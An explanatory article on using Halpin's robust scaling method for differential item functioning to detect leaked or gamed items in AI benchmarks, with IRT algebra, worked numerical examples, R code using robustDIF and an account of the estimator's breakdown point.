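# Finding leaked and gamed benchmark items with robust item response scaling, and how many of them a capability score can tolerate

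## Leaked items, item response theory and the missing common scale

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish the share a model gets right, and readers take it as a measure of some capability, such as programming or mathematical reasoning. If part of the benchmark was in the model's training data, or the developer tuned the model for the benchmark, the score reflects both capability and prior exposure, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

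Examination boards face a similar problem when questions leak before an exam, and psychometrics, the statistics of testing, has methods for dealing with it. One candidate for AI benchmarks is robust scaling, which puts two groups of test-takers on a common ability scale with an estimator that ignores outlying questions, and then flags those questions. It works without knowing beforehand which questions are clean. Halpin (2022) developed the method in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* for human tests, with cross-cultural studies of human development in mind, where a translated question may not work as the original did. Using it on leaked benchmark questions is an extrapolation, and whether it is a good one depends first on how a leak changes a question's statistical properties.

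### Leaked, gamed and compromised items

Psychometricians call a test question an item. A *leaked item* is a benchmark question that was in a model's training data, verbatim or reworded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a verbatim case from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of one task, django__django-11099, and returned parts of the task description and of the human-written fix word for word, including the line numbers. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or specific wording for some tasks, and there was evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

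Rewording makes a leak much harder to spot. The task in item 297 of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found an equivalent function in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. Its variable names differ and it uses recursion where the benchmark's solution uses a stack, but a model that has learned it can solve the benchmark item.

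A *gamed item* is a question on which a developer raised the score by optimising for the benchmark itself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, on leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" for the company's Llama 4 model. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Picking the best variant for each benchmark raises the score even if no items have leaked.

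A *compromised item* is one that has been leaked or gamed, and an *exposed model* is one for which at least some items are compromised. An item can be compromised for one model and clean for another, so comparing groups of models can reveal compromised items.

Exposure to a benchmark item does not guarantee a higher score. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activations, cites work by Magar and Schwartz that separates memorisation, where the model has stored the item, from exploitation, where the stored item changes the answer. Because a model can memorise an item without exploiting it, any method that works from right and wrong answers can find only the leaks that a model exploits.

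### The two-parameter logistic model

A plain average gives every item the same weight. Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that this treats items as interchangeable, although they differ in difficulty and in how informative they are about ability. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Researchers already apply it to AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the items, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes.

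The version that matters here is the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), one of the standard forms that Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review:

logit P(correct) = a × ability + d

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A probability of 50% is a logit of 0, and 73% is a logit of about 1. The intercept d is the logit for a test-taker of ability zero, so a higher d means an easier item. The discrimination a is the slope, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The item's difficulty is −d/a, the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

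An item with a = 1.5 and d = −1.5 has a difficulty of 1. A model of ability 0 has a logit of −1.5 and gets the item right 18% of the time. Models of ability 1 and 2 get it right 50% and 82% of the time. With a = 0.5 and the same difficulty, the three figures would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item would separate strong models from weak ones less well. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the 2PL reduces to the simpler Rasch model.

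The item response model assumes that a single ability drives the answers, and that among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item carries no information about success on another. Language models may well violate this. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* adds a term to the logit because language models with the same overall performance can differ systematically in which items they do well on.

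### A leak as a shift in the intercept

Suppose an item has leaked to one group of models but not to another. An exposed model will get it right more often than its ability predicts. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when an item is easier or harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. In the 2PL, the simplest form of DIF is a different intercept for each group. The intercept is d for the reference group and d + δ for the exposed group, and a leak makes δ positive.

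Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2023), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, interpret δ as a log-odds ratio between two people of the same ability, one from each group. A professional licensing test with 170 items and 1,624 candidates, analysed by Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019) in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, gives an idea of its size. The testing programme had investigated the exam and believed that 64 of the items were compromised, but the analysis did not use those labels. It estimated the advantage from knowing an item beforehand at 0.895 logits, with a 95% credible interval from 0.758 to 0.959. The odds of a correct answer were therefore about 2.4 times as high as for a candidate of equal ability without that knowledge, which still left a correct answer far from certain.

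A constant shift is one way to model a leak. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) uses a more extreme model, in which anyone who knows a leaked item always answers it correctly and everyone else responds as they would if it hadn't leaked. The two models give different curves. For the item above, with a = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the chances of a correct answer are as follows.

| Ability | Clean item | Leaked item, constant shift of 0.895 | Leaked item, 30% of the group always correct |
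|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 35% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| 2 | 82% | 92% | 87% |

In the last column, the advantage shrinks from 1.21 logits at ability 0 to 0.42 at ability 2. Weak models gain most, since strong models would have solved the item anyway. The curve therefore becomes flatter as well as higher, so a 2PL fitted to the exposed group will have a lower discrimination and a higher intercept. Psychometricians call a gap that varies with ability, like this one, non-uniform DIF, and a constant gap uniform DIF.

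The evidence on how a leak changes an item is less direct for AI benchmarks. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) present *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, and found that language models tended to score higher on items available online than on the rest. But this compares different items, not the same item across two groups of models, and questions that circulate online may be easier anyway.

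### Differences in ability, and a scale that nobody has fixed

Groups of models also differ in ability. If exposed models have an average ability of 1 and reference models an average ability of 0, the exposed models will do better on nearly every item, leaked or not. Psychometricians call a real difference in ability between groups *impact*. On the example item, impact alone would lead to roughly 50% correct answers from exposed models and 18% from reference models.

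DIF therefore concerns test-takers of equal ability, as Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in their review, *Differential Item Functioning*. They also warn that a flagged item needs to be inspected before any conclusion is drawn about it, since leaks are not the only cause of DIF.

The trouble is that nobody observes ability. Evaluators estimate it from the same answers in which they are looking for DIF, and those answers fit more than one story. Raise the ability of every model in the exposed group by a constant c, and at the same time lower every item's δ in that group by a × c. The logit for any item is then

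a × (ability + c) + d + (δ − a × c) = a × ability + d + δ

which is what it was before. The two changes cancel on every item and for every model, so every probability stays the same.

If the item with a = 1.5 and d = −1.5 leaked with δ = 0.9, an exposed model of ability 0 has a logit of −1.5 + 0.9 = −0.6 and gets it right 35% of the time. The success rate is the same if the item is clean and the model's ability is 0.6, because the logit is then 1.5 × 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.6. This second explanation requires every item that was clean in the first to be harder for the exposed group; an item with a discrimination of 1, for example, now has δ = −0.6. An evaluator should probably find that far-fetched, but the reasons for doing so come from outside the data. Testing more models on the same items would give more precise estimates of the probabilities, but both explanations would still fit them.

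Fitting the 2PL separately to each group does not help either. Each fit needs an arbitrary origin and unit, usually chosen so that the group's mean ability is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Ability 0 then means "average for an exposed model" in one fit and "average for a reference model" in the other. To compare the items, the evaluator has to convert one scale to the other, which requires items that work alike in both groups, but the comparison was meant to find those items. Halpin starts from this circularity in developing robust scaling, and treats DIF detection and scaling as two sides of one problem. When discriminations may also differ between groups, the unit of the scale is undetermined as well as its origin.

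*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) runs into the same obstacle when comparing translated versions of benchmarks given to the same set of language models. It does not attempt a DIF test for each item, because classical DIF methods need groups equated on ability. Ability is ill-defined in this setting, since the language of the test itself changes how well the models perform overall.

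### What happens with the wrong anchor

The traditional solution is to choose some items as *anchors*, which the analyst assumes work alike in both groups and uses to fix the common scale. Setting δ = 0 for one anchor rules out any c other than zero, which is enough to fix the scale in the simple case of constant shifts. This depends on the assumption being right, and an item chosen as an anchor may in fact work differently in the two groups.

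Wallin and Huang work through an example with five Rasch items. On the intended scale, the first three have no DIF, the fourth has a shift of 0.6 and the fifth has a shift of 0.8. An analyst who wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor sets its shift to zero, which subtracts 0.8 from every item's shift.

| Item | Shift on the intended scale | Shift with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
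| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

This example represents a benchmark with two leaked items. The item with the worst leak looks clean by construction. The three clean items appear harder for exposed models than they should be, and the other leaked item shows a small shift in the wrong direction. The exposed group's estimated mean ability rises by 0.8 logits, so its advantage from having seen the questions is counted as capability. No check of model fit will reveal the mistake, because the values in both columns predict exactly the same answers.

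Changing the anchor does not change the differences between items. Relative to item 1, item 5 is 0.8 logits easier for the exposed group than for the reference group in both columns. The analyst can therefore tell that the two items behave differently, but not whether item 5 leaked or something made item 1 harder, since either could produce the same gap.

### Why clean items are hard to name

Exam boards can make their own anchors. *Detecting Suspect Examinees* (Smith, 2017) proposed giving candidates an extra set of "security items", presumed uncompromised, and comparing their results on those items with their results on the regular exam. A few AI benchmarks allow a similar comparison. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each draw on several cognitive skills, has 615 public items and 205 private ones under a single IRT calibration. *GIM* scored every model separately on each part and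 found no model with the systematic advantage on public items that contamination would produce.

An ordinary public benchmark has no private part, so the evaluator would have to show for individual questions that no model in the comparison had trained on them. Most commercial models' training data are secret. Olmo 3's are open, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that restate a benchmark task or supply the insight needed to solve it. They found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem and for at least 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They then ran the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Passing a developer's decontamination is therefore very weak evidence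 that an item is clean.

When the training data are closed, researchers can search the web for benchmark items instead. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, online. Their best combination of search engine and language model agreed with human annotators on 71% of items. It was usually right when it reported a match, with a precision of 0.86, and mainly erred by missing copies. This is the more harmful kind of error when choosing anchors, because each missed copy puts a leaked item in the anchor set.

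Some statistical tests avoid the search. *Excess Separability* describes one that checks whether a model assigns higher probability to the benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order, which it should not do unless it has seen the file. The test gives a valid p-value for the dataset as a whole, but it cannot show that a particular question did not leak, and it misses paraphrases and questions that leaked one at a time.

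Wallin and colleagues use leaked exam questions as an example of a setting where the analyst knows neither which test-takers had advance knowledge nor which items are safe. The analyst can pick anchors from the response data by some rule of thumb, but Halpin objects that the analyst then runs the later tests as if the anchors had been known all along.

### What "anchor-free" means

Methods that need no named anchor still need an assumption to fix the scale, but it concerns the whole set of shifts rather than particular items. One such method is to choose, from all the equivalent sets of shifts, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the five-item example, this sum is 1.4 for the original column and 2.6 for the column with the wrong anchor. No equivalent set has a sum below 1.4, because the sum is smallest when the median shift is zero, and the median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8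 is already zero. Here the method recovers the intended scale without anyone having to say which items were clean.

The median rule succeeds because three of the five items were clean. If the median shift had been 0.6, the rule would have put the origin at 0.6. The rule assumes that most items have no DIF, which psychometricians call sparsity. Wallin and Huang state that sparsity takes the place of the named anchor and that the responses alone do not supply it. Robust scaling uses a different estimator but makes a similar assumption, and its formal guarantee holds only when no more than half the items have DIF.

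For AI benchmarks, the assumption has to hold for the effects of leaks on scores, which can extend to items that were not copied. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. With exact copies of MBPP items, accuracy rose by 16.6 percentage points on the training half and by 2.4 points on the other half. By a rough conversion from average accuracies, the copied items gained about 0.6 logits relative to the rest, which is the kind of difference a DIF analysis is designed to detect. With reworded copies, accuracy rose by 8.7 points on the training half and 7.2 points on the other, so most of the difference between the halves disappeared.

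On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about short stories, training on exact or reworded copies of half the items raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model's general reasoning had not improved, though it scored close to chance on those puzzles throughout. When the researchers mixed in reworded copies at the rate they estimated for real training data, three different models gained 13 to 17 points on the items with copies and 10 to 11 points on the items without. A gain shared by all items is a change in c in the algebra above. An anchor-free analysis would attribute that gain to ability and could detect a leak only from the remaining difference of a few points.

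## Robust scaling step by step

An examination board that issues a new version of a test each year can reuse some old questions to place the new candidates on last year's scale. Psychometricians call this test equating. Each reused question gives its own estimate of how much stronger the new candidates are, and a question that has since leaked gives a different estimate from the rest. Halpin applies the same idea to every item in a DIF analysis. Each item gives an estimate of the ability gap between two groups, the estimates from clean items agree up to sampling error, and items with DIF appear as outliers.

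### One estimate of the gap per item

The evaluator first fits the 2PL separately to the reference models (group 0) and the exposed models (group 1), setting the mean of ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in each fit. Each item then has an estimated slope a0 and intercept d0 from the reference group, and a slope a1 and intercept d1 from the exposed group.

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the exposed group's ability in the reference group's units. An exposed model with ability x on its own group's scale has ability μ + σx on the reference scale. Its logit on a clean item is therefore

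a0 × (μ + σx) + d0 = a0σ × x + (d0 + a0μ)

Apart from sampling error, the fit to the exposed group will find a slope a1 = a0σ and an intercept d1 = d0 + a0μ. The difference between the intercepts, divided by the exposed group's slope, is

Y = (d1 − d0) / a1 = μ / σ

The ratio μ/σ is the scaling parameter, which Halpin writes as θ. Every clean item gives the same value, however hard or discriminating it is. For example, the item from the previous section has a0 = 1.5 and d0 = −1.5. In an exposed group with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, it has a1 = 0.75 and d1 = 0, so Y = 1.5/0.75 = 2, which equals μ/σ = 1/0.5. A leak that raises the intercept by δ adds δ/a1 to Y. A leak of 0.895 logits, the size estimated for the licensing exam, would raise this item's Y from 2 to about 3.2.

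Dividing by a0 would give μ itself, a more natural quantity, but only for items with the same slope in both groups on a common scale. Dividing by a1 gives μ/σ even when the slopes differ. If the exposed group's slope on the common scale is a\*, then a1 = a\*σ and d1 = d0 + a\*μ, so the ratio is still μ/σ. Halpin prefers μ/σ because it lets the analyst test intercepts and slopes separately.

With unlimited data, the clean items would all have the same Y value. Their Y values differ only because the item parameters are estimated with error, and the fitting software reports the size of that error. In an ordinary regression, by contrast, the points scatter around the line even in the whole population. Halpin regards this difference as a reason to be aggressive about outliers. His reasoning depends on the 2PL holding in both groups and on clean items having no DIF at all. Neither is assured for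 language models, and some benchmark items will probably have small amounts of DIF unrelated to leaks. Given enough data, the method will flag those items too.

### The standard error of a clean item

To decide whether a Y value is an outlier, the analyst needs its standard error. The delta method approximates the variance of a formula from the variances of its inputs. For two independent groups it gives

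var(Y) = [Y² var(a1) − 2Y cov(a1, d1) + var(d1) + var(d0)] / a1²

The trouble is that Y appears on the right-hand side. A leaked item has an inflated Y, which can inflate its own standard error and help to hide the leak. Halpin's solution is to compute the variance that the item would have if it were clean. A clean item has Y = θ, so θ replaces Y:

τ(θ) = [θ² var(a1) − 2θ cov(a1, d1) + var(d1) + var(d0)] / a1²

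Suppose θ = 0.5, a1 = 1, var(a1) = 0.04, each intercept has a variance of 0.015, and the covariance is zero. Then the null variance is τ = 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04, which gives a standard error of 0.2. Suppose a leak has moved the item to Y = 1.00. Computing the variance from the item's own Y would give 0.07 and a standard error of 0.26, which puts the item 1.9 standard errors from θ, just inside the usual limit of 1.96. With the null variance, the item is 2.5 standard errors away and falls outside the limit.

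### Reweighting with the bisquare

The null variance requires a value for θ, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. The procedure therefore starts from a rough value, the median of the Y values, and improves it in rounds. Let u = (Y − θ)/√τ be an item's distance from the current estimate in standard errors. Halpin uses Tukey's bisquare function,

ψ(u) = u × (1 − (u/k)²)² if |u| ≤ k, and ψ(u) = 0 otherwise

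where k is the cutoff. The estimate is the θ at which the sum of ψ(u)/√τ over all items is zero. Dividing ψ(u) by u gives the item's weight, w = (1 − (u/k)²)². An item exactly at θ has a weight of 1. Halfway to the cutoff the weight is 0.56, nine tenths of the way it is 0.04, and beyond the cutoff it is zero. Statisticians call estimators of this kind redescending, because the pull of a data point grows with distance at first and then falls back to nothing.

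Each round has three steps:

1. Compute τ and u for every item from the current θ.
2. Compute the weights w.
3. Replace θ with the weighted mean Σ(wY/τ) / Σ(w/τ).

The rounds stop when θ no longer changes. Items with zero weight at that point are the flagged items, so one calculation produces both the scale and the list of suspect items.

The cutoff comes from the false positive rate α that the analyst is willing to accept, usually 5%. An item's own Y pulls the estimate slightly towards itself, so the gap between them varies a little less than Y does. If no item has DIF and the errors in the Y values are independent, the estimate has variance v = 1/Σ(1/τ) and the gap has variance τ − v. This gives the test statistic

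T = (Y − θ) / √(τ − v)

which for a clean item approximately follows a standard normal distribution when there are many test-takers. In the 2022 version of the method, an item gets zero weight when |T| exceeds 1.96, or equivalently when Y is more than 1.96 × √(τ − v) from θ. (Halpin's paper divides the residual by τ instead of √τ and adjusts k to match, which leads to the same weights.)

The 5% applies to each item separately. A clean benchmark of 500 items would have about 25 false flags, so an evaluator who wants a short list needs a smaller α or a correction for multiple testing.

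### Ten items, three of them leaked

An invented benchmark has ten items, each with a slope of 1 and a standard error of 0.2. Seven clean items have Y values scattered around 0.50, and three leaked items have Y values near 2. Because each slope is 1, the leaks add 1.4 to 1.6 logits, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four to five.

The mean of the ten values is 0.95, almost twice the true gap. The median is 0.535. With τ = 0.04 for every item, v = 0.004, and the cutoff is 1.96 × √0.036, or about 0.37. The first round starts from the median. All three leaked items are more than 1.3 away from it, so they get zero weight. The weighted mean of the other seven is 0.504, and after another round the estimate is 0.500.

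| Item | Y | Weight at the median (0.535) | Final weight (θ = 0.50) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.86 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.99 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 8 (leaked) | 1.90 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 9 (leaked) | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 7.9 |
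| 10 (leaked) | 2.10 | 0 | 0 | 8.4 |

The procedure flags exactly the three leaked items. With the mean as the scaling parameter and the same cutoff, it would flag nine of the ten items. The leaked items would look too easy for the exposed models, and six clean items would look too hard. A textbook outlier rule based on the mean and standard deviation of the Y values would flag nothing. The standard deviation is 0.73, so the rule flags only items more than 1.43 from the mean, and the worst leak is 1.15 away.

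The result also depends on the starting value. Starting from the mean of 0.95, the reweighting eventually reaches 0.50, but only because item 7 happens to lie just within the 0.37 cutoff. If that item had been at 0.55, every weight would have been zero, leaving nothing to average. Starting from 2.00, the procedure would stay there, because the three leaked items agree at that value and the clean items have no weight.

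The flag can miss a milder leak. Suppose an eleventh item had leaked but its Y was only 0.80. It would be 0.30 from the estimate, too close to be flagged, but its weight would be just 0.12, so it would do little damage to the scale.

### What a strict cutoff costs

When the data are clean, robust estimators are normally less precise than they could be, because they give less weight to good observations in the tails. Analysts usually limit this loss by choosing a cutoff that only gross outliers exceed. Halpin wanted protection against many modest outliers, which requires a much lower cutoff, and argued that the lower cutoff loses no precision in large samples when no item has DIF.

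The data points here are items, whose number stays fixed while the number of test-takers grows. In the usual theory, the number of data points grows while each point stays as noisy as before, so some good points always lie in the tails. Here, every clean Y moves closer to θ as test-takers are added, so for any fixed cutoff, however low, the bisquare weights of all clean items approach 1. The estimate then approaches the precision-weighted mean, whose variance v is the smallest possible if the errors are independent. In the ten-item example, a clean item 0.10 from θ has a weight of 0.86. With a hundred times as many test-takers, the typical distance would be about 0.02, and the weight at the same cutoff would be above 0.99.

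This reasoning assumes a fixed cutoff, but a cutoff tied to a false positive rate shrinks along with the standard errors. With four times as many test-takers, the standard error in the example falls to 0.1 and the cutoff to about 0.19, so a clean item still has a 5% chance of falling outside. The procedure, as analysts run it, therefore never reaches the limit that the efficiency result describes. The usual formula for the efficiency of such an estimator is the square of the mean of ψ′(u) divided by the mean of ψ(u)². For many clean items with independent normal errors and k = 1.96, this gives 0.26²/0.15, or about 45%, so the variance of the estimate is a little over twice the minimum.

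This loss of efficiency hardly affects which items the procedure flags when a benchmark has hundreds of items. With 500 clean items and a standard error of 0.2 each, the smallest possible standard error for θ is 0.009, and at 45% efficiency it is 0.013. Both are tiny compared with the 0.2 for a single item.

In the software's *technical notes*, Halpin has since identified other faults in the original argument. It relied on the unstated assumption that the errors in different items' Y values are uncorrelated, which is false for many IRT estimators because the parameter estimates all come from the same test-takers. It also mishandled the factors that scale the residuals. The revised procedure sets k at 1.96 for every item, which in the example widens the cutoff from 0.37 to 0.39. By the formula for T, a clean item would then lose all its weight about 3.9% of the time instead of 5%. Halpin recommends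 following the estimation with a separate test of each item, which also uses T but computes the variance of the gap between Y and θ from the full covariance matrix of the Y values. An item can therefore keep a little weight and still fail the test, and the test is the better basis for flagging it.

### Looking for a second solution

The example has two values of θ at which the reweighting can settle, 0.50 and 2.00. To see such rival solutions, Halpin plots the objective that the estimator minimises,

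R(θ) = Σ ρ(u), where ρ(u) = 1 − (1 − (u/k)²)³ if |u| ≤ k, and 1 otherwise

An item beyond the cutoff adds 1 to the total and an item exactly at θ adds nothing, so R is roughly the number of items that the solution leaves out. In the example, R is flat at 10 between the two clusters. It dips to 3.5 at θ = 0.50, where the three leaked items are beyond the cutoff, and to 7.4 at θ = 2.00, where the seven clean items are. The method takes the lower minimum, which belongs to the larger cluster.

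Here the choice is easy, but if two minima were nearly equal in depth, it would be unclear which group of items is the deviant one. Low cutoffs make this more likely, because each candidate solution can ignore a large part of the data. Halpin suggests lowering α during estimation, which widens the cutoff and smooths out small dips, and then testing the items at the intended α. This would not remove the second minimum in the example, because no clean item affects an estimate of 2.00 until the cutoff exceeds 1.40, which is more than seven standard errors. The alternative is to report both solutions and judge which makes more sense. For a benchmark, that might mean searching online for copies of the items in each cluster.

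### Slopes, and both parameters together

Some leaks flatten an item's curve as well as raising it. If 30% of the exposed group always answers correctly, the example item from the previous section rises by an average of only about 1.1 logits per unit of ability between 0 and 2, instead of 1.5. The analyst can look for such changes by repeating the procedure with the ratio of the slopes:

Z = a1 / a0 = σ

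This holds for every item without DIF on its slope. The null variance is

var(Z) = [σ² var(a0) + var(a1)] / a0²

The median, the bisquare and the flags then work as before, with σ in place of θ. For two groups with the same spread of ability, the flattened item would have a Z of about 0.74, compared with 1 for a clean item. When the ratios have a long right tail, as they often do, Halpin advises working with log Z, whose target is log σ and whose null variance is var(Z)/σ².

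A joint test combines the two gaps, Y − θ and Z − σ, into one statistic:

Q = (Y − θ, Z − σ) Σ⁻¹ (Y − θ, Z − σ)ᵀ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the two gaps. For a clean item, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so Q exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. If the two gaps were uncorrelated, Q would be the sum of the squared test statistics for the intercept and the slope.

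Halpin ran all three tests on ten items from UNICEF's Early Childhood Development Index, for which caregivers report what a young child can do. The data covered 412 children in Fiji and 978 in Vietnam. The intercept test flagged six items, the slope test two and the joint test seven. One item asked whether the child recognises the numbers from 1 to 5. Its intercept statistic was −0.26, which is unremarkable, but its slope statistic was 3.15. The squares of these two statistics add up to 10.0, but the joint statistic was 18.3 because it also accounts for the correlation between the gaps. The plots of R had a clear minimum for both scaling parameters. A conventional likelihood ratio test of intercept and slope together, run after an attempt to select anchors, flagged all ten items.

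Six of the ten intercepts were flagged, so most of the items did not support the chosen scale. Halpin did not think the method had failed, because the shifts went in both directions and the minimum was clear. The first reason would apply less to leaks, which mostly shift items in the same direction.

### Running it in R

Halpin's package robustDIF carries out these calculations in the statistical language R. It reads the item parameters and their covariance matrix from models fitted with the packages mirt or lavaan. With one table of right and wrong answers per group, the whole analysis takes a few lines:

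```
library(mirt)
library(robustDIF)

fit0 <- mirt(answers_reference, 1, itemtype = "2PL", SE = TRUE)
fit1 <- mirt(answers_exposed, 1, itemtype = "2PL", SE = TRUE)

parms <- get_model_parms(list(fit0, fit1))
mod <- rdif(parms, fun = "d_fun2", alpha = .05)

summary(mod)   # estimate and a test for each item
plot(mod)      # the objective R
```

The setting `fun = "d_fun2"` selects the Y of the paper. The package numbers the groups 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, so the exposed group's slope, a1 in the formulas above, is a2 in its documentation. As Halpin explains in *Package 'robustDIF'* (2026), the default, `d_fun3`, divides the difference in intercepts by the root mean square of the two slopes. It also responds to DIF on the slope, though less strongly. The settings `a_fun1` and `a_fun2` test the slopes through Z and log Z. The joint test is not ready yet, and Halpin lists multi-parameter tests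 as under development.

By default, the package runs the reweighting from three starting values: the median, the centre of the tightest half of the Y values (the least trimmed squares estimate), and the lowest point of R on a grid. It returns the solution with the lowest R and stores any others, which an evaluator should check along with the plot.

*Differential Item Functioning Using Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2026) demonstrates the package on simulated data for five items, using `d_fun3`. The true gap between the groups is 0.50, and item 1 has DIF worth half a standard deviation of ability. The robust estimate of the gap is 0.38, with a standard error of 0.09. Item 1 is 0.35 above this estimate and item 5, which has no DIF, is 0.36 below it, so a ranking by raw deviation would put item 5 first. The test flags only item 1 because the standard error of the deviation is 0.10 for item 1 and 0.24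 for item 5, which gives test statistics of 3.6 and −1.5.

The same output includes a test of whether DIF changes the estimated ability gap. The test compares the robust estimate with the plain mean of the item values. In the demonstration both are 0.38, because the high value of item 1 and the low value of item 5 cancel, so DIF on an item does not always distort the comparison of the groups. In the ten-item example, however, the mean overstates the exposed group's advantage by 0.45.

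An audit of language models raises two practical problems that the demonstration does not. First, if every exposed model solves an item, as can easily happen when the item is badly leaked, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its intercept is infinite and the item has no usable Y. Second, the standard errors assume independent test-takers, which is doubtful for models that share a developer or a base model. For fits from mirt, the package can compute a covariance matrix that allows for clusters of related test-takers, and model families would be natural clusters.

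*Package {aiDIF}* provides a second implementation, which its developers checked against robustDIF. It deals with tests that an AI system marks, not tests that AI systems take.

### Robust statistics in test equating

Long before this method existed, Stocking and Lord (1982) described how the scaling problem arises both in equating and in studies of item bias, in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*. They considered robust statistics in an appendix but dismissed them. According to Halpin, they measured each item's distance from the centre in units of the median absolute deviation, which measures how widely the Y values are spread. Enough bad items can distort this unit as well as the estimate. Robust scaling instead uses the null variance, which is based on the precision of the parameter estimates.

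He returned to the idea in a 2013 thesis, *Robust scale transformation methods in IRT true score equating*. The usual practice was to detect and remove outlying common items, which tends to increase random error in the equated scores and make the remaining items less representative of the test's content. He instead used robust regression to reduce the influence of such items. According to Halpin, He also considered leaving outliers out but rejected this to preserve content coverage. That concern matters less in a search for leaks, since an item with zero weight stays in the benchmark and is only excluded from setting the scale.

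Wang and colleagues applied robust regression directly to DIF in 2022. As Wallin and Huang describe it, their method fits a line relating one group's item parameters to the other's and treats each item's residual as its DIF. Halpin thinks the main advantage of robust scaling over this method is that it sets a separate cutoff for each item, based on a chosen false positive rate. Halpin also says that perhaps the crucial difference from all of this earlier work is that robust scaling uses θ in place of Y in the null variance. The proof that a minority of bad items cannot push the estimate arbitrarily far relies on this substitution.

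## How many compromised items the scale can tolerate

In the ten-item benchmark of the last section, the procedure flagged all three leaked items. With seven, it would have failed, because the leaked items would have formed the larger cluster and the procedure would have used them to set the scale. Statisticians call the share of bad data at which an estimator fails in this way its breakdown point.

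### The breakdown point

Take a benchmark of m items with values Y, and let S be any estimator of the scaling parameter. Corrupt n of the items by adding arbitrary amounts to their Y values, and call the result Y′. The corrupted share is ε = n/m, and the largest bias it can cause is

b(ε) = sup |S(Y) − S(Y′)|

where the supremum runs over every way of corrupting that many items. The finite-sample breakdown point is the smallest share for which this bias has no upper limit:

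ε\* = inf {ε : b(ε) = ∞}

The data points are items, so the share refers to items however many models take the test.

One item is enough to break the mean. If item 10 in the example moves from 2.10 to 1,002.10, the mean of the ten values rises by 100, and a larger push would move it further. The mean therefore has a breakdown point of 1/m, which for a benchmark of 500 items is 0.2%. The same change leaves the median at 0.535. With ten values, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth, and neither can be dragged off to infinity until five items have moved. Its breakdown point is 1/2. (Some textbooks count the largest harmless number of points instead of the smallest harmful one. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, does so and gets 0 for the mean and, with ten values, 4/10 for the median.)

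Loh also notes that no estimator that moves along with the data has a higher breakdown point than the median. The condition excludes useless estimators, such as one that always returns 0.5 however corrupted the data are.

### Why the starting value decides

Robust scaling starts from the median and improves on it in rounds. Halpin's Theorem 2 states that the improved estimate has the same breakdown point as the starting value, so a start at the median gives 1/2. The proof looks at a single step of Newton's method, which in the notation of the last section is

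θ₁ = θ₀ + [Σ ψ(u)/√τ] / [Σ ψ′(u)/τ]

where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. Suppose θ₀ is finite. The numerator is then bounded, because the bisquare never exceeds 0.29k however far away an item lies. Halpin excludes a zero denominator by assumption. That leaves the null variances τ, which could ruin the step if they grew without limit. They depend on the precision of the item parameters and on θ₀, but not on the item's own Y, so a finite start gives finite variances. The step therefore ends at a finite value, and so does any finite number of further steps.

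The assumption about the denominator is restrictive for a function like the bisquare, whose slope is negative in places, but Halpin points out that reweighting does not need it. Each round of reweighting averages only the items within the cutoff of the current value, so the estimate can't move in one round by more than the largest cutoff, which is 0.37 in the example.

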